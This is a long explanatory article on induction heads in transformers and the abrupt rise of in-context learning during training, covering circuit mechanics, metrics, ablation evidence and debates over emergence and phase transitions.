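# Induction Heads and the Sudden Arrival of In-Context Learning: Does a Capability Jump Void Earlier Understanding?

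## What is in-context learning, and why does its sudden arrival matter?

In-context learning is the improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from earlier text in its input, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A model that has processed ten pages of a novel predicts the eleventh better than it would without them, because the names, the style and many of the phrases have already appeared. The large language models behind today's AI assistants are mostly transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Transformers gain most of this ability in a short stretch near the start of training, rather than steadily throughout. During the same stretch, a small mechanism called the induction head forms inside the network. Researchers have analyzed its parts and understand it unusually well.

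### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, a program feeds the model real text, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token a little more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens.

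A model's error is measured by its loss, which for a single prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, about 0.69 nats if it gave one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would have a loss of about 11.1 nats on every token, which is roughly where an untrained model begins. A loss lower by *d* nats means that the right token received e^*d* times as much probability.

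Researchers track how a model changes during training by saving copies of it, called checkpoints. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) is the study from the AI company Anthropic that tied the jump in in-context learning to induction heads. Its small models trained for 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 50 steps, or 200 per model. Its larger models, which had up to 13 billion weights, had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, and the gap between checkpoints doubled each time. Researchers can't tell whether a change that happened between two consecutive checkpoints was sudden or gradual within that gap.

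### The parts of a transformer

The standard description of a transformer's internals for this kind of work comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the final vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream, and there is one for each position in the text. A last step converts the final vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

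A normal layer has two halves. If *h* stands for the residual stream on entering the layer, the computation is

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary small neural network) works on each position separately. For example, it takes the vector at position 40 and computes an addition to it, without using the vectors at other positions. Only the attention half moves information between positions.

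Several attention heads run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. A head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and a head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head then averages the values using these weights, transforms the result, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from is separable from what it takes. Each depends on a different set of the head's learned parameters and can be studied on its own.

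A transformer without attention could therefore do no in-context learning. Elhage and colleagues call this case a "zero-layer" transformer. It can only predict the next token from the present one, so at best it reproduces the statistics of word pairs, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Any use of earlier text depends on attention heads, though the MLPs may then do further work on what the heads have brought over. This is why researchers looking for the mechanism of in-context learning have largely studied attention heads.

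### Two things called in-context learning

The phrase "in-context learning" became popular for a narrower ability than the one defined above. In a few-shot prompt, the user writes out several worked examples of a task and then an unfinished one. For example, the prompt might pair "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then end with "goodbye". A capable model supplies the French without being retrained to translate. Interest in this ability took off with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers tested the model with an instruction but no examples (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many as would fit into its context window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot. Averaged over 42 benchmarks,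 few-shot performance also improved faster with model size than zero-shot performance.

In the broader sense, in-context learning is any use of the context to better predict later tokens, whether or not the context presents a task. Useful context might include the document's language, a recurring surname or the format of a list. Later tokens in a document are on average easier to predict than earlier ones, and the size of the drop in loss measures how much the model gets out of the context. Olsson and colleagues credit this approach to Jared Kaplan and co-authors, who used it in their 2020 work on scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size, data and loss.

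*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) treats few-shot learning as one small part of a much wider range of in-context learning. By its definition, a sequence task requires in-context learning whenever the best possible predictor that sees the whole history outperforms the best possible predictor that sees only the current item and its position. Very simple tasks meet this condition, such as reproducing an item after a delay, or working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big. A network trained on the first task with arbitrary vectors can store and return vectors that never occurred in its training, which is a minimal form of learning something new from the context. On this account, few-shot learning differs only in that every example in the context relates its input to its output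 in the same way. The paper also counts following instructions, playing a role and continuing a series of numbers as in-context learning.

This is a persuasive way to organise the behaviour, but a shared definition doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism, and Lampinen and colleagues allow that different kinds of in-context learning may have different mechanisms that interact or interfere. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) gives direct evidence that the two common measures can depend on different attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt took both measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. For few-shot learning, they gave the model ten worked pairs and a query and counted correct answers. For the broad sense, they measured the fall in loss between an early and a late token. In all but the smaller models, disabling one group of heads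 did much more harm to few-shot accuracy, while disabling another group had more effect on the fall in loss. A statement such as "induction heads explain in-context learning" can therefore be right in one sense and wrong in the other. Yin and Steinhardt use "in-context learning" for the few-shot ability, which is the more common usage. For studying the jump, it is more convenient to use "in-context learning" for the broad ability and "few-shot learning" for the narrow one, because the jump was found in the loss.

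### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues reduced the broad ability to a single number, the in-context learning score. They ran each checkpoint over 10,000 stretches of text, each 512 tokens long, and averaged the loss at each position. The score is the difference between two of those averages:

score = (average loss at the 50th token) − (average loss at the 500th token).

A higher score means that the model gains more from the 450 tokens in between. Olsson and colleagues' formal definition reverses the subtraction, which makes the score negative. Yin and Steinhardt flipped the sign so that higher is better, and renamed the score "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues call their choice of positions somewhat arbitrary, but they tried others and reached the same conclusions. The 500th token is near the end of the stretch, and by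 the 50th a reader would already know the language and the type of document, so the score leaves out those easy early gains.

After the jump, the score in their models is about 0.4 nats, up from less than 0.15. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the correct token gets on average about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. This average is a geometric mean, because the score is calculated from average log probabilities. If the average probability were 5 per cent at the 50th token, it would be about 7.5 per cent at the 500th.

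That modest average can hide large effects on individual tokens. Suppose extra context made no difference to nine tokens in ten but raised the probability of the tenth from 1 per cent to 55 per cent. The average loss would fall by the same 0.4 nats. A mechanism that does nothing most of the time but is very effective when a name or phrase recurs would produce this kind of result.

Because the score is a difference, it can be misleading. It can rise because the model has become worse. When Olsson and colleagues disabled heads that were not induction heads, the score often rose. Their explanation is that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more room for context to help. The score is also nearly the same for a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights, although the large model predicts better at every position. The large model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens,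 before the range the score covers. A steady score through the rest of training also doesn't show that the mechanism behind it stays the same. The loss at token 50 keeps falling, so the model may need additional machinery to gain the same 0.4 nats from a better starting point. The score is good for detecting a sudden change, but it is a poor guide to how much a model can do with its context, and it doesn't show which parts of the model are responsible.

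### Understanding a model from the inside

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioural study from mechanistic study. Behavioural study treats the model as a black box and records which outputs follow which inputs, while mechanistic study examines the computation that turns inputs into outputs. Elhage and colleagues compare mechanistic study to the work of a programmer who has only a program's compiled machine code and tries to recover readable source code from it.

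A mechanistic claim identifies certain parts of the model and describes what each one does, for example, "This head copies into every position some information about the token just before it." A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, and a claim about a circuit also has to specify which parts use the output of which others.

Researchers can test claims like these by changing the network. The most common method is ablation, which means removing a part and running the model again to see what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a knockout experiment in genetics, in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. They ablated a head by replacing its output with zeros. Yin and Steinhardt instead used the head's average output, because the rest of the network may never receive all zeros in normal use, in which case some of the damage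 would come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the head. If a head does the job someone has claimed for it, removing it should harm the behaviour in question, and harm it more than removing another head chosen at random.

Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the circuit still produces the behaviour when everything outside it is replaced by activity from an unrelated or corrupted input. Real circuits seldom meet both standards in full while remaining small. By the survey's estimate, they typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. One reason is redundancy. When two heads do similar work, removing either one may have little effect, so a null result from an ablation is weaker evidence than a positive one.

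Understanding is thus a matter of degree, and it is most complete for very simple models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and includes MLPs. An ablation also tests a claim about only one checkpoint, and Barez and colleagues caution that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may not apply to others of the same model.

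### The question

A developer might examine a half-trained model, work out what its main circuits do, find nothing dangerous, and continue training. Barez and colleagues argue that if a capability can appear after a little more training, behavioural tests of the half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. Olsson and colleagues raise the same worry about harmful behaviour, and add that in-context learning itself makes a model harder to predict, since the model can behave differently after a long context than at the start. One might hope that knowledge of a model's internal workings would remain accurate for longer than test results do.

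When a capability appears suddenly, earlier findings about the model's insides may or may not still hold. If every jump invalidated them, researchers would have to start over each time, and there would be little point in studying a model before its last jump. But a circuit could also survive a jump unchanged while new circuits form beside it, or an old description could stay accurate but cover a smaller share of what the model does. These outcomes would set research back by very different amounts, and the suddenness of a jump does not by itself show which of them has occurred.

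The induction head is a good test because the change in behaviour is abrupt and easy to measure, and because researchers know the mechanism that forms along with it. In the smallest models, they understand it down to the weights. They can therefore compare the network's internals before, during and after the jump, rather than relying on behaviour alone to judge whether the earlier account still holds.

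## How does an induction head work?

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the context. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more probable as the next token. For example, a tokenizer may split the Harry Potter name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Once the name has appeared in the context, an induction head can predict "ley" the next time "urs" comes up, even if the name was not in the training data.

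The job takes two attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues worked out how the two fit together in small transformers without MLPs.

### The circuit on four tokens

Suppose the context is A B C A and the model has to predict the fifth token.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at B then encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A. The stream has hundreds of dimensions, so the head can add information about A without disturbing the information about B.

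In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the last position from the current token, A. It computes each key from the "preceded by" information at that position and largely ignores the token there. The query therefore matches the key at B, which follows A. The head attends to B and copies B's identity to the last position, which raises B's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The table gives the numbers for a match score of 4 at B and 0 at every other position.

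| Position | Token | Preceded by | Score from the last A | Attention from the last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

The induction head attends to the token after the earlier A. It can find that token because the previous-token head has already copied information about the earlier A to the next position. If the induction head matched the current A directly with the earlier one, it would only have A to copy.

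This procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues ran their model on a string of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. If the current token has not occurred before, these heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and copy almost nothing from it. If A has occurred twice, once before B and once before D, both keys match equally well, so the simplest kind of induction head divides its attention between them.

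### Where to attend and what to copy

Write x(i) for the residual stream at position i. A head's attention score from position i to an earlier position j is

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j),

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K combines the matrices that produce queries and keys. The head turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax:

a(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / Σₖ e^score(i, k), summing over all positions k up to i.

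The head then adds Σⱼ a(i, j) W_OV x(j) to the stream at position i, where W_OV = W_O W_V combines the value and output matrices.

In the first layer, x(j) is the token's embedding, the vector that the matrix W_E assigns to it. A last matrix, W_U, converts the final stream into logits. Elhage and colleagues call W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E the query-key (QK) circuit and W_U W_OV W_E the output-value (OV) circuit. Each is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table shows how strongly one token attends to another, and the OV table shows how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token.

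The induction head is in the second layer, so its input also contains whatever the first layer added. Let e(j) be the embedding of the token at position j, and let P be the previous-token head's W_OV matrix. If that head puts all its attention one position back, and we ignore the other first-layer heads, then

x(j) = e(j) + P e(j−1).

Using this for the keys, and the current token's embedding alone for the query, gives

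score(i, j) = e(i)ᵀ W_QK e(j) + e(i)ᵀ W_QK P e(j−1).

The first term compares the current token with the token at j. The second compares the current token with the token *before* j. In an induction head, the second term dominates and is large when the two tokens it compares are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output. They call the corresponding arrangements for queries and values Q-composition and V-composition.

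"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" looked for composition by multiplying the matrices of each pair of heads and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. A software bug distorted the diagram it first published. The corrected diagram still shows K-composition between the induction heads and the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

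With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read. Elhage and colleagues instead used eigenvalues to check whether a matrix copies. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. For the OV circuit, v stands for some mixture of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to this mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values is near 0. This ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive.

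The same test works for matching, using the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E, where positive eigenvalues mean that tokens tend to match themselves. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads scored close to the maximum on both tests. Elhage and colleagues consider the objection that this result is circular, since they had picked these heads for their strong K-composition. They answer that strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues, and that the selection had no bearing on the OV circuits.

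The eigenvalue test is strong evidence of copying, but not proof. Positive eigenvalues show that a matrix copies on average, but particular tokens can be exceptions. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so the first token would lower its own logit.

### Why the match must be sharp

With four positions, a match score of 4 is enough to put most of the head's attention on B. B has a weight of e^4, or about 54.6, and each other position has a weight of e^0 = 1, so the attention on B is 54.6 / (54.6 + 3), or about 0.95. With 512 positions, the same score gives 54.6 / (54.6 + 511), or about 0.10. To put 0.9 of its attention on B, the head then needs a score of ln(9 × 511), or about 8.4. In a context of 8,192 tokens, the length that Olsson and colleagues used in training, it needs about 11.2.

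These differences have a large effect on the prediction. Suppose full attention on B would raise its logit by 5. Attention of 0.1 would then raise the logit by 0.5, which multiplies the odds of B by about 1.6. Attention of 0.9 would raise it by 4.5, which multiplies the odds by about 90.

The special token at the start raises the score a match needs. The token must score fairly high to absorb the head's attention when there is no match, and a real match must then score higher. If the start token always scores 8, a match needs a score of about 10.4 to get 0.9 of the attention over 512 positions.

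The match score also depends on both heads. If the previous-token head put only half its attention on the previous token, the "preceded by" signal would be half as strong, and a match score of 8.4 would fall to 4.2. Attention on B would drop by much more than half, from 0.9 to about 0.12.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at B can depend only on B and its position. As Olsson and colleagues point out, no earlier head has brought in information about the token before B, so the attention score can't depend on that token.

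One-layer models instead learn what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the present token together make a third more likely, as "keep" followed some way later by "in" makes "mind" more likely. In one of their one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raising their probability. This is a crude form of in-context learning, but it relies on a learned table of which tokens tend to follow which. Skip-trigrams also produce characteristic mistakes. A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because where it attends and what it predicts depend on separate tables.

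In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the task as outputting, at every position, the token that came after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They prove that a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision can solve it only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed, and p need only grow with the logarithm of the length.

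The proof uses a standard communication problem. Alice has k arbitrary bits. Bob has a number i and wants to know Alice's i-th bit, but only Alice can send a message and she doesn't know i, so she has to send at least k bits. They then build a sequence in which Bob's tokens alternate with Alice's bits. Bob's tokens are all 0 except for a question mark just before Alice's i-th bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark. The correct answer to the induction task at the last position is the bit Bob wants.

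A single attention layer, however, only takes weighted averages over positions. For each head, Alice can summarize her half of the sequence with one average vector and one total weight, which take on the order of mp bits. She can compute these without knowing i, because with one layer the keys and values at her positions depend only on her own bits. Across all h heads, her message is on the order of hmp bits, so hmp can't be much smaller than k.

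The theorem concerns growth with length, so it doesn't always settle what a real model can do at a given length. A one-layer model with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision has an hmp of about 147,000, far above a context length of 8,192, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it could solve the task in some elaborate way. The simpler point about keys explains why it can't use the induction circuit. Sanford and colleagues also cite experiments by Bietti and co-authors (2023), who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

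A model can get the preceding token into the keys without a second layer. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), the input vector at each position already includes the identity of the previous token, so a one-layer model has the information it needs. Other designs, such as the "smeared-key" models of Olsson and colleagues, mix each key with the keys of neighbouring positions. In an experiment in *Phase Space Attention* (2026), a learned filter could mix the previous position into the keys, the queries or both. After training, the mixing ratio was −1.04 for the keys and −0.01 for the queries, which were left almost unchanged. The filter thus supplied the same kind of information as a previous-token head.

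### What the simple account leaves out

Even in two-layer models, the four-token account describes only part of what the heads do. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced the heads' attention scores with idealized versions and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained. Exact previous-token attention preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a rule of attending to exact matches and to the first token preserved about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens in a row preserved another 10 percentage points.

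Redwood's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the whole circuit. In causal scrubbing, researchers state which parts of the network matter for a behaviour, then replace the activity in all the other parts with activity from an unrelated text. If they are right, the loss should stay the same. Redwood's model had two layers of eight heads, and two heads in the second layer were induction heads. On text chosen to suit induction, running those two heads on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of that 0.053 increase each hypothesis could recover.

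The simple account restored 35 per cent. Tested separately, its claim about the values restored 90 per cent and its claim about the keys 79, but its claim that the queries come from the current token's embedding alone restored only 51. One reason for the low query score is that several first-layer heads attend mainly to the current token or to earlier copies of it, and their output changes the representation that the induction heads receive. Another is that the induction heads use information from the last three tokens, probably because they respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. An account that included both effects restored 86 per cent, and a less specific one restored 91. These percentages aren't true fractions, since they can fall below zero or exceed 100, but the gap between 35 and 86 is large. The shifted key is part of the mechanism but not all of it, even in a tiny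 model.

Two attention layers are enough to match on more than one token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gives a construction with one head per layer that can match on any fixed number of preceding tokens, although it needs MLPs between the layers.

### A second route, and a definition by behaviour

Olsson and colleagues also report evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. GPT-2 adds a positional embedding, a vector that encodes the token's place in the text, to the residual stream at the start. In A B C A, a head in an earlier layer attends from the second A to the first and copies the positional embedding for position 1. The induction head computes its query from this embedding, shifted forward by one, and so attends to position 2, where B is. This shift is easy if the embeddings follow sine waves, because a matrix can then perform it as a rotation.

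This is Q-composition, since the earlier head's output enters through the query. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained can't use this route because they use position to compute queries and keys but never write it into the residual stream. Rotary position encoding, a popular method, also keeps position out of the stream. Olsson and colleagues describe the GPT-2 mechanism only briefly, so their description is better evidence that a second route exists than that the route is common.

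A search of the weights for K-composition with a previous-token head could miss a head of this kind. Nor could Olsson and colleagues trace the full circuit in large models, where MLPs lie between the attention layers. They therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must do two things:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends from the current token to the token that came just after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
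- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, repeated them four times after a start token, and averaged the attention each head gave to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Because the tokens were random, a head couldn't score well just by copying plausible next words. To measure copying, they calculated how much the head raised each token's logit and what share of the total increase went to the attended token, then rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. An induction head must have both properties. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that do well on prefix matching but have negative copying scores, and these don't count as induction heads.

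The weight-level definition requires K-composition with a previous-token head and an OV circuit that copies. The behavioural definition covers any mechanism that produces the right attention and output, including the one in GPT-2. In small attention-only models, the two kinds of measurement agree well. In a large model, a high score shows that a head *can* perform literal induction, but not how it does so or what else it does on ordinary text. Some of these heads also help with translation or pattern matching. Scores also form a continuum, so the cut-off is partly a matter of choice. A report that induction heads persist through training is therefore a claim about behaviour, unless the researchers also traced the circuit.

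### Matching features instead of tokens

Ordinary text often repeats a pattern without repeating the exact tokens. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied how induction heads handle this in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They described the residual stream in terms of features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that correspond to recognizable properties. If the stream at position i is roughly a sum of features, with feature a present at strength f(a, i) along a direction d(a), the attention score becomes

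score(i, j) ≈ Σₐ Σ_b f(a, i) f(b, j) d(a)ᵀ W_QK d(b).

Each pair of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position, thus contributes a definite amount to the score.

One of their examples is a poem in which a line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam". The word "gleam" has not appeared before, so there is no exact match, yet one head attends strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest contribution to the attention score pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. A line break has no sound, so earlier layers must have moved that information there, as a previous-token head does in the simple circuit. The matching in this head is inexact, but the copying is quite literal, since the main input feature is "the current token is a line break" and the main output feature makes a line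 break more likely.

Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, pairs of antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". Heads in early layers tend to copy literally, and looser matching appears mainly in the middle layers. Heads can also copy more abstract content. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words or phrases rather than single tokens.

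This makes induction harder to measure. Luger and colleagues calculated an induction score that resembles the prefix-matching score but uses ordinary text. It counts only exact repeats, so it leaves out the attention from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". A head can score low and still do a lot of induction over features.

A head can have more jobs than the one it is known for. Earlier work had identified a head in Haiku 3.5 that helps track the width of a line of text. When Luger and colleagues examined the same head on a broad range of text, they found that it also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and connects the pieces of long words. The earlier description was correct but covered only one of three jobs.

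## What changes suddenly in training, and do induction heads cause it?

An induction head improves predictions where text repeats, so if a model acquires these heads within a short stretch of training, its in-context learning score should rise at the same time. Olsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in 34 transformers, with one training run per model. The small models had one to six layers, and some lacked MLPs. The larger ones had 13 million to 13 billion weights.

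### Four changes in the same window

In models with more than one layer, the score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the small models it rose earlier, between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues call this window the phase change, and estimate that over 75 per cent of the final score develops in it. Before the window, the loss largely stopped falling around the 50th token of the context, so the models gained little from a longer text. Afterwards it kept falling well past that point.

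At the same time, some heads' prefix-matching scores rose steeply and the loss curve had a small bump. A loss curve normally flattens as training goes on, but this one became steeper for a while before flattening again, which happened nowhere else in training. The curve averages over so many tokens that a new skill such as arithmetic would barely show up in it, so a visible bump means that many predictions changed.

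The fourth change was in the pattern of errors. Olsson and colleagues chose 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded every checkpoint's loss on each token. Each checkpoint is then a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and a training run is a path through that space. They drew the paths in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points differ most. The paths of the multi-layer models turned sharply during the window, while the path of the one-layer model did not.

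The in-context learning score, the bump and the turn all come from the model's losses, so they are three measurements of one change in behaviour, not independent pieces of evidence. Only the fourth, the prefix-matching score, measures the heads.

A change in the training settings could also have caused all of this. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change that generally coincides with the window. But in the small models, the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so the increase ended inside their window. This increase is unlikely to be the cause, because the small one-layer models had the same schedule and no jump, but it may have affected the timing. Small models trained only on books went through the same sudden change, so the change doesn't depend on one dataset.

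### "The Dursleys" and "Mrs Potter"

To see which predictions had changed, Olsson and colleagues took a passage from the start of Harry Potter and compared each token's loss at the beginning and end of the window. Most of the differences were at repeated words. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which appears several times in the passage. It became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had occurred twice before, both times followed by "Dursley", and the model now predicted "Dursley" again.

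The new mistake is better evidence of copying than the new success, because almost any improvement in the use of context would help with a name that keeps coming up. The error on "Mrs Potter" fits a mechanism that copies whatever came next last time, and it is hard to explain as a general gain in ability. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a single passage is only an illustration.

### How abrupt is the change?

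The large models had too few checkpoints to show the shape of the change. For the four smallest models in that series, the relevant checkpoints are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of these is inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. Any two quantities that increase during that window will seem to increase together, and Olsson and colleagues accept that this weakens the evidence from large models.

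In the small models, the rise is a steep slope across many of the roughly 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens, a window that takes up about a fifth of the training run. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports an even slower change in another small model, where the induction circuit formed over two stages of training that ended at steps 9,000 and 17,500 out of 49,900. "Abrupt" therefore means fast compared with the rest of training, though the circuit still takes many steps to form.

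The date of the change also depends a little on the measure. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tracked four measures on repeated random tokens in a model with 125 million weights. For individual heads, they measured the best prefix-matching score and the best head's contribution to the right token's logit. For the whole model, they measured accuracy (how often the right token ranked first) and the right token's average rank among all candidates. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the others. The right token can climb from last place to second among the vocabulary's 50,257 tokens without changing accuracy.

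### Could the choice of metric create the jump?

Accuracy can hide progress for much longer than this. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the sudden abilities reported in large language models were artefacts of the metric. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument, a right-or-wrong score can jump even though the probability of a right answer rises smoothly.

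Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. Its chance of getting all ten right is the tenth power of these numbers, which rises from 0.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent to 35 per cent. Someone who scored only complete answers would see almost no improvement and then a sudden jump, even though the average loss per token fell steadily from 0.69 nats to 0.36 to 0.11.

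This objection is weak when applied to the in-context learning score, because the score is a difference between two average losses and has no threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) even cites this type of loss as a measure that improves smoothly and predictably as models grow. If measuring the loss is the recommended way to avoid false jumps, a jump in the loss itself needs another explanation. The original objection also concerned differences between small and large models, whereas the phase change happens within a single training run.

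The prefix-matching score has no threshold either, but it measures attention, which is computed with a softmax. As the match score grows, the softmax makes attention on the right token rise slowly at first and then steeply, so a steady change in the weights can produce a sudden change in attention. The softmax is part of the network, not of the researchers' scoring method, and the prediction depends on the attention it produces. The jump is therefore real, and the steepness helps explain it.

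The evidence that other abilities emerge suddenly is mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results from training checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and a squared error on the probabilities all began to improve only after the model's overall loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained from different random starting points to add numbers still fell into clusters of better and worse performers under a continuous measure of error. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of thousands of models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Each claimed jump therefore has to be checked separately, and the jump in in-context learning passes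 its check.

### Is it a phase transition?

Olsson and colleagues took the term "phase change" from physics and suggest the change may be analogous to melting ice. Aoyama and colleagues use "phase change", "phase transition" and "emergence" interchangeably. Physicists use "phase transition" more narrowly, to mean that a different state of the system comes to have the lowest free energy as a quantity such as temperature passes a critical value. A curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again doesn't establish this, because it could also come from a network in which one part is of little use until another part works.

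There is a precise version of the idea for learning. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, set it out using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. After *n* training samples, the region of possible weights around a given solution has a free energy of roughly

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the solution's loss and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of how precisely the solution constrains the weights. A Bayesian learner favours the region with the lowest free energy.

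Suppose solution A is simpler than solution B, with a lower λ, but less accurate. The learner prefers A at first and switches to B when n(L_A − L_B) exceeds (λ_B − λ_A) ln n. If their losses differ by 0.01 nats and their λs by 100, the switch comes at about 117,000 samples. Around that point, the odds go from about 150 to 1 in favour of A to 150 to 1 in favour of B within about 1,100 samples. This is close to what physicists call a phase transition, even though every term in the formula changes smoothly with n.

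Researchers disagree about whether real training goes through phase transitions as a Bayesian learner does. Ordinary training follows a single path through the possible weights, while a Bayesian learner compares all of them at once. Wang and Murfet cite some theoretical and experimental support for a link between the two, but call it a hypothesis rather than a theorem. To show that induction heads form in a true phase transition, researchers would need to identify the competing solutions and compare their losses and learning coefficients. The curves in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" aren't enough to show this, so it is safest to use "phase change" only as a name for a stretch of training.

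### Induction heads and attention sinks

It can also be unclear which event the name refers to. Many heads in a trained transformer are attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Researchers sometimes discuss the appearance of sinks and induction heads together, as if all attention heads formed at the same time. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, dated the two separately in three open models with about a billion active weights each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs.

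Xu compared the attention each head gave to a target position with the attention it gave elsewhere. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the induction target was at least 50 times the baseline, and as a sink if its attention to the first token was at least 30 times the baseline. The table shows the first checkpoint, in billions of training tokens, at which each model reached three milestones.

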